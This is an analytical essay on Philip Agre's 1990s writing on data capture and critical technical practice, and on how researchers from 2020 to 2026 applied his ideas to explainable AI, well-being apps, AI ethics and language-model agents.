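Agre wrote that many separate organisations would record people's activities, that the recording would change those activities, and that the data would be put to new uses. In 1994 this was as much a description as a prediction, because trucking companies were already monitoring their trucks, and he wrote that capture had "deep roots in the practices of applied computing". He showed foresight by recognising a general pattern in these systems years before most people carried a device that could record their activities.

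With hindsight, the profile stated other claims more sharply than Agre had. Agre wrote that organisations "somehow induced or obligated" people to fit their actions to the grammar, and his examples were library patrons and truck drivers. This is quite different from people willingly handing over their fears and desires, as many social media users later did. The profile also recast his argument about how to do AI research as a prediction about how AI would be used. Neither the capture paper nor the face recognition essay discusses disinformation, so that claim more likely comes from Agre's political writing.

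Agre also missed things. He listed marketing among the uses of captured records, but he expected systems that guess at people's interests to work well only where errors mattered little. Advertising turned out to be an enormous example, because advertisers can be wrong about most people and still make money. In a July 1994 passage preserved by Elon University, he imagined a database that would replace truckers' radio warnings about police, and judged that it "would probably not work" because it would remove the "social glue" that held the truckers together. He may have been right about the lost solidarity, but the navigation app Waze works without it, and millions of drivers now use the app to report police to one another.

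Many of his forecasts were hopeful. In a June 1994 article quoted by Elon University, he proposed a "wireless consumers' movement", in which shoppers would scan a bottle of wine and learn that another shop sold it for a few dollars less. Phones can now do this, but no such movement formed. In another article that month, also quoted by Elon, he suggested that better data on the costs of driving might substantially reduce road deaths, pollution and stress. About 41,000 people died on American roads in 1994 and about 43,000 in 2021, although Americans drove more by then. The first issue of *The Network Observer* (1994) called computer networks vital to democracy.

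Some of his best predictions were about ordinary life. In the 2001 article, six years before the first iPhone, he expected people to carry all their relationships with them all the time, so that "divided attention becomes the rule" and every place would be "for everything all the time". He also described mobile payments and wearable medical monitors that would bring banks and clinics into every place.

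### Whether anyone listened

Researchers did take notice of Agre's work. In 1998 Felix Stalder forwarded Agre's *Yesterday's tomorrow* to Nettime, a mailing list on Internet culture, describing it as part of a "deep shift" in American thinking away from utopian ideas of cyberspace. *The New Media Reader*, a widely used anthology, reprinted the capture paper in 2003. A Hungarian journal translated the face recognition essay as *Az arcunk nem vonalkód* in 2005. Rotenberg was executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center when it publicised that essay in 2001.

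Agre was one of several critics. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the Tampa cameras, as did an alliance of police and crime victims with more than 65,000 members, and about a hundred people protested in Ybor City. Coyle recalls that her 1994 talk "Access, not Just Wires", about what was driving the development of the Internet, prompted Agre to write about the humanity missing from the web.

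Tampa's officials also heard the objections, but enough of them disagreed to keep the cameras. According to Brey, the city council split 3–3 after a public hearing, and the mayor cast the deciding vote for the cameras. A motion to end the contract failed 4–2 in August 2001. The September 11 attacks the next month strengthened the case for the technology. The issue of the digest that summarised Agre's essay also reported that airports might adopt face recognition.

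Capture was also harder to picture than surveillance, and Agre's own work helps to explain why that mattered. In January 1994, according to Elon University, he predicted conflicts over what "privacy" ought to mean and urged people to defend an expansive understanding of it. In *Imagining Surveillance*, a 1999 draft about two films, including Michael Radford's version of *1984*, he argued that the public will accept a privacy policy only if its basic concepts fit the way people already imagine privacy. Big Brother gives people a vivid image of surveillance, but a librarian scanning a bar code, an example of capture, does not look like a threat.

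## How critics of machine learning use Agre, 2020–2026

Critics of machine learning have mostly taken up Agre's 1997 proposal for a critical technical practice and paid less attention to his warnings about data collection. Some use it as a method for redesigning systems. Others make it part of a programme for AI ethics, or read his essay as an account of how an engineer comes to doubt his own field.

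### Explanations for people

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought back to AI research the four moves that Sengers and colleagues drew from Agre. Explainable AI aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Ehsan and Riedl attribute the moves to Agre, but their list closely follows the 2005 HCI summary by Sengers and colleagues, with the same four steps in the same order and the same vocabulary of core metaphors and margins.

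Ehsan and Riedl make only small changes. They look for assumptions as well as metaphors, and for new practices as well as new technology. They also drop the instruction to invert the metaphor and ask designers only to bring neglected aspects "to the center of attention", which avoids the question of what the opposite of a metaphor would be. They take their definition of reflection from the 2005 paper and thank Sengers in their acknowledgements.

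They also credit Agre with opening the way to research on "situated action", which is too generous, since Suchman was already working on it and had influenced him.

Ehsan and Riedl found that research on explainable AI put the model at the centre and left the person who wanted the explanation at the margin. Researchers treated explainability as a property of the model and tried to show how the model worked internally. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that explainability may instead lie in the person, or in the interaction between person and machine. For example, an engineer and a passenger in the same self-driving car need different explanations.

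Their example is a program that gave reasons for an AI player's moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Sixty people explained moves aloud while the game paused, which produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. A neural network then learned to translate the state of the game and the player's move into a reason like the ones people had given. One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven window around the frog that the AI player used. Another received the whole screen and produced longer reasons.

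People who watched videos of the game generally preferred the detailed reasons, but these could mention trucks or logs that had not affected the AI player's move. Ehsan and Riedl accept this because they want the reasons a human might have given for the same move, and they give up some accuracy about the program's workings to get them quickly. Their approach marginalizes anyone who wants to know why the frog actually moved. The program also predates their use of the four moves, which they used to set an agenda for later work.

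That agenda does question one of the field's usual goals, persuading people to accept a machine's output. Ehsan and Riedl describe a hospital where an AI system sets the order in which radiologists review cases. A mistake could leave an emergency patient waiting, so they ask whether explanations should sometimes encourage doubt. They don't know how to evaluate such an explanation, and reflective design had faced much the same difficulty.

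By 2024 explainable AI had reached something closer to an impasse in Agre's sense. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, cite studies that found popular explanation techniques ineffective. Large language models made the problem worse, because they have hundreds of billions of parameters and often run on company servers that outsiders can't inspect. Even with full access, knowing what activates a single neuron would not help a schoolboy use ChatGPT for his homework. When Ehsan asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own papers, it invented the authors' names and added a third part to the paper's two-part framework, an error he almost missed.

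Ehsan and Riedl therefore propose explaining what surrounds the model. In one design, users can see what their colleagues did with the system's earlier advice, and why. A salesman whose software recommends a price might learn that most of his colleagues had rejected such recommendations, and that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. In a study of people who used AI in sales, cybersecurity and health care, this information helped them judge how much to trust the system. The design comes closer to completing Agre's cycle than the *Frogger* program did, since it answers a recurring difficulty with a different kind of technology, though it leaves the model unchanged.

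### Assumptions inside the models

In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) applied Agre's method to the models of people in well-being technologies. They examined three products by using them or revisiting their design, and looked for moments when a product's model of a person did not fit the person.

The first was Clue, an app that predicts menstrual periods. It tells people whose cycles vary that they might want to turn off its predictions, and it recommends hiding irregular cycles from the data. Yet 22% of the people had irregular cycles in a study of 1.6 million cycles that Zhu and colleagues cite. Clue's advice resembles what Agre called capture, since users who follow it adjust their own records to suit the model.

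Jichen Zhu had helped to develop the second product, a fitness app. It learned whether each user was more motivated by seeing people who were more active or less active, and then showed more of the preferred kind. On reflection, she and her colleagues noticed a flaw. The app measured a preference in one social setting and then changed the setting, assuming the preference would stay the same.

The third was the Oura ring, which tracks sleep, heart rate and temperature and calculates a daily "readiness" score. One of the researchers wore it for six months, during which she had recurring dizziness, chest pain and mild fever. In June 2024 the ring detected a change in her temperature and suggested its rest mode, although her readiness score was high. Her scores soon looked strong again and she returned to the normal mode, but she did not feel well. The app had no mode for uncertain periods between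 the two.

Zhu and colleagues argue that more data alone would not fix these faults. Adding people with irregular cycles would shift Clue's average, but the app would still compare everyone with an average. They suggest that Clue could instead help users find out what makes their own cycles vary, and that the fitness app could show users how much its model of them differs from how they see themselves.

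The group did not build or test these suggestions. The evidence comes largely from the researchers' own experience, and they say it does not generalise. They also acknowledge that many people use period trackers to prepare for the next period. An app built around irregularity would still have to offer those people some kind of forecast or another reason to use it.

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) looked for ontological assumptions, which are assumptions about what exists. In their opening example, a chatbot drew a tree with a trunk and branches but no visible roots, and drew much the same after the user mentioned that she was from Iran. A botanist might have included the fungi that connect the roots of neighbouring trees.

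Haghighi and colleagues cite Agre as one source of their method for probing systems whose inner workings they could not inspect. They asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard) 14 questions each. When asked what a human is, the chatbots started from a biological individual and offered other views, such as people as interconnected beings, only when the researchers asked for them. The chatbots also tended to list Western schools of thought separately but group others under broad labels such as "Indigenous ontologies". The researchers concluded that the models had learned from more varied material than their answers usually showed, and that adding more varied data therefore might not change those answers.

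Haghighi and colleagues put each question to each chatbot only once, and newer models have since replaced all four. Some answers were about the chatbots' own training data, a subject on which chatbots are unreliable. The group did not claim to have audited the systems. Their exercise shows what kinds of assumption to look for, but it is much weaker evidence of how common those assumptions are.

### A programme for AI ethics

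*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, appeals to Agre partly from inside the industry, since two of the three worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The paper argues that patterns of power from the colonial period persist in how companies develop and test AI. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, first tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there, and then used them in Britain and the United States.

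Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics: developing a critical technical practice of AI, learning from the people AI affects, and forming political communities with them. They want criticism throughout technical work instead of an impact assessment at the end. In fairness research, this means asking whom a mathematical definition of fairness protects, because a system can satisfy the definition and still harm people. In safety research, which tries to make systems do what people intend, it means asking whose intentions count. They take a similar approach to diversity and government policy. They also suggest that AI can help expose injustice, as when researchers used it to study how psychiatric readmission differs by race and type of insurance.

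An example from earlier in their paper shows how Agre's approach can work here. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It relied on how much each patient's care had cost, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones. Relying on cost assumed that sicker people have had more money spent on them. Predicting spending more accurately would not have removed that assumption.

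The programme is looser than Agre's method. It covers research, testing, policy and activism, and it starts from injustice, whereas Agre told researchers to start from technical trouble. This makes it harder to tell when a diagnosis is wrong. For example, weak data protection explains Cambridge Analytica's choice of countries fairly well without reference to colonialism. Mohamed and colleagues could reply that colonial history affects which countries have weak laws, as they argue about labour regulation, but they don't say what evidence would count against such an explanation.

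*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) accepts Agre's split identity but considers it insufficient. The paper borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, a choice between options that matter about equally but in such different ways that no common scale can rank them. More data and better mathematics cannot settle such a choice, so engineers should not make it alone, however thoughtful they are.

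Dobbe and colleagues find such choices throughout development, including whom to consult, which facts about people the model should represent, how to test it, and whether people can object to it or refuse to take part. They argue that developers should give people ways to dissent at each point and be prepared not to build the system if serious disagreement continues. This would let users influence what gets built, whereas Sengers and colleagues invited them to reflect.

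It is less clear how much influence they would have. One of the paper's examples is a public face recognition system that vulnerable groups can opt out of. But the system would presumably have to scan people's faces to identify those who had opted out, and Agre wanted the law to forbid such systems altogether. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that a few companies control much of AI development, and they call for democratic oversight strong enough to restrain those companies. Their framework shows developers where disagreements are likely to arise, but it doesn't establish who should decide when the affected groups want different things.

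### Changes of mind

Other readers are more interested in how Agre's thinking changed than in what he built. In *Critical Technical Awakenings*, Malik and Malik (2021) begin with his account of how he stopped reading philosophy as a description of mechanisms, then add two later stories. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who worked for Microsoft in India, oversaw at least ten projects that used technology to improve education and found that the technology never made up for a lack of good teachers. The cryptographer Phil Rogaway began to question his field in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how little privacy ordinary people had online.

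Their colleagues knew many of the same facts but reacted differently. Toyama once appeared on a panel with Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop Per Child, who dismissed his conclusions so confidently that Toyama wanted to agree with him. Malik and Malik infer that evidence is not enough, and that people also have to reflect on the assumptions they use to interpret it.

Malik and Malik add that people need a community of others with similar experiences. The education researcher Mezirow studied women who returned to college in mid-life and described ten stages of personal change. In one, a person realises that others have gone through something similar. Malik and Malik find this stage missing from all three stories, and suspect that the lack of a community is one reason critical technical practice "largely languished" outside design and HCI. They also mention that Agre left academia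 and never clearly said what the practice would look like.

They warn engineers who have such an experience not to abandon technical work, because they can still criticise it in terms that other engineers understand. They also suggest that Agre's own awakening was incomplete. As they read him, he exchanged one kind of elite knowledge for another and overlooked what people learn from living with disadvantage. This is a fair criticism of the essay, although his notes on washing dishes took everyday experience, in this case his own, very seriously.

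Three published stories cannot show how often engineers change their minds like this, because engineers who read some philosophy and kept their views are unlikely to have written essays about it.

Suchman and the researchers Sireesh Gururaja and David Widder have since described their careers and their joint study of how the US military funds research. In the 2024 study, they examined the Defense Department's calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argued that even calls for "basic research" drew academics into military aims. Agre was unsure whether military funding had influenced his own ideas. Old funding calls cannot settle that question, but they are better evidence than memory of what the funders wanted.

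### Makers and critics

The computer scientist Alan Blackwell (2025) doubts that one person can have Agre's split identity as both maker and critic. He thinks the deeper divide is between makers and critics.

Much of the recent work fits his view. Haghighi and colleagues analysed systems that other people had built. Mohamed and colleagues set out a programme, and Zhu and colleagues stopped before the last of the four moves, building the alternative. Ehsan and Riedl did build things, but their criticism was mild, and in 2020 they wrote that attention to the model was "rightfully invested".

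Agre and Sengers are the obvious counterexamples. Zhu, who criticized her own fitness app, is a more recent one, but she did so after the app was developed and with a different team. It may be easier to be a maker and a critic in turn than both at once. Agre's method requires little more than doing them in turn, because it alternates between building something and working out why it ran into trouble.

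### From planning to learning

It is also uncertain how much of Agre's criticism applies to machine learning. He attacked a theory of how people think and act, whereas most machine learning, as Malik and Malik point out, is designed to perform particular tasks, not to explain the mind. Dobbe and colleagues believe that much technical research has moved beyond the old critiques. Their example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning is in some ways closer to Agre's picture of everyday activity than to the planners he criticised.

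Agre's argument about vocabulary has lasted better. In a second exercise, Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a program that uses a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated world. Its main components are called memory, reflection and planning. The program scores each of a character's memories for importance. When the scores add up to a set limit, usually two or three times a day, it draws general conclusions from the memories, which the developers call "reflection". Haghighi and colleagues object that the word makes a procedure for summarising text sound like human thought. Agre had made the same complaint about "planning", another of the component names.

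The scores also depend on assumptions about what matters in life, such as the default assumption that a breakup is important and breakfast is not. A user can set a character's stove on fire and she may respond, but the program never revises its initial short description of her personality.

Agre's attention to how researchers formulate a problem also applies to machine learning. Even when a model finds its own patterns in the data, people choose what it should predict, as when they used medical spending to stand for medical need. Dobbe and colleagues cite Agre's 1994 paper on capture when they discuss systems that try to learn what people value. They doubt that such systems can learn this properly without new kinds of surveillance and new roles for the people being observed.

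These criticisms do not show what a learned model is unable to do. Blackwell describes language models as purely imitative, which may still be fair for a chatbot that draws the same rootless tree for everyone but is wrong as a general limit on what these models can produce. They do learn first by predicting text, much of it written by people. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. A model could not have produced that construction by copying an earlier version, because there was none.
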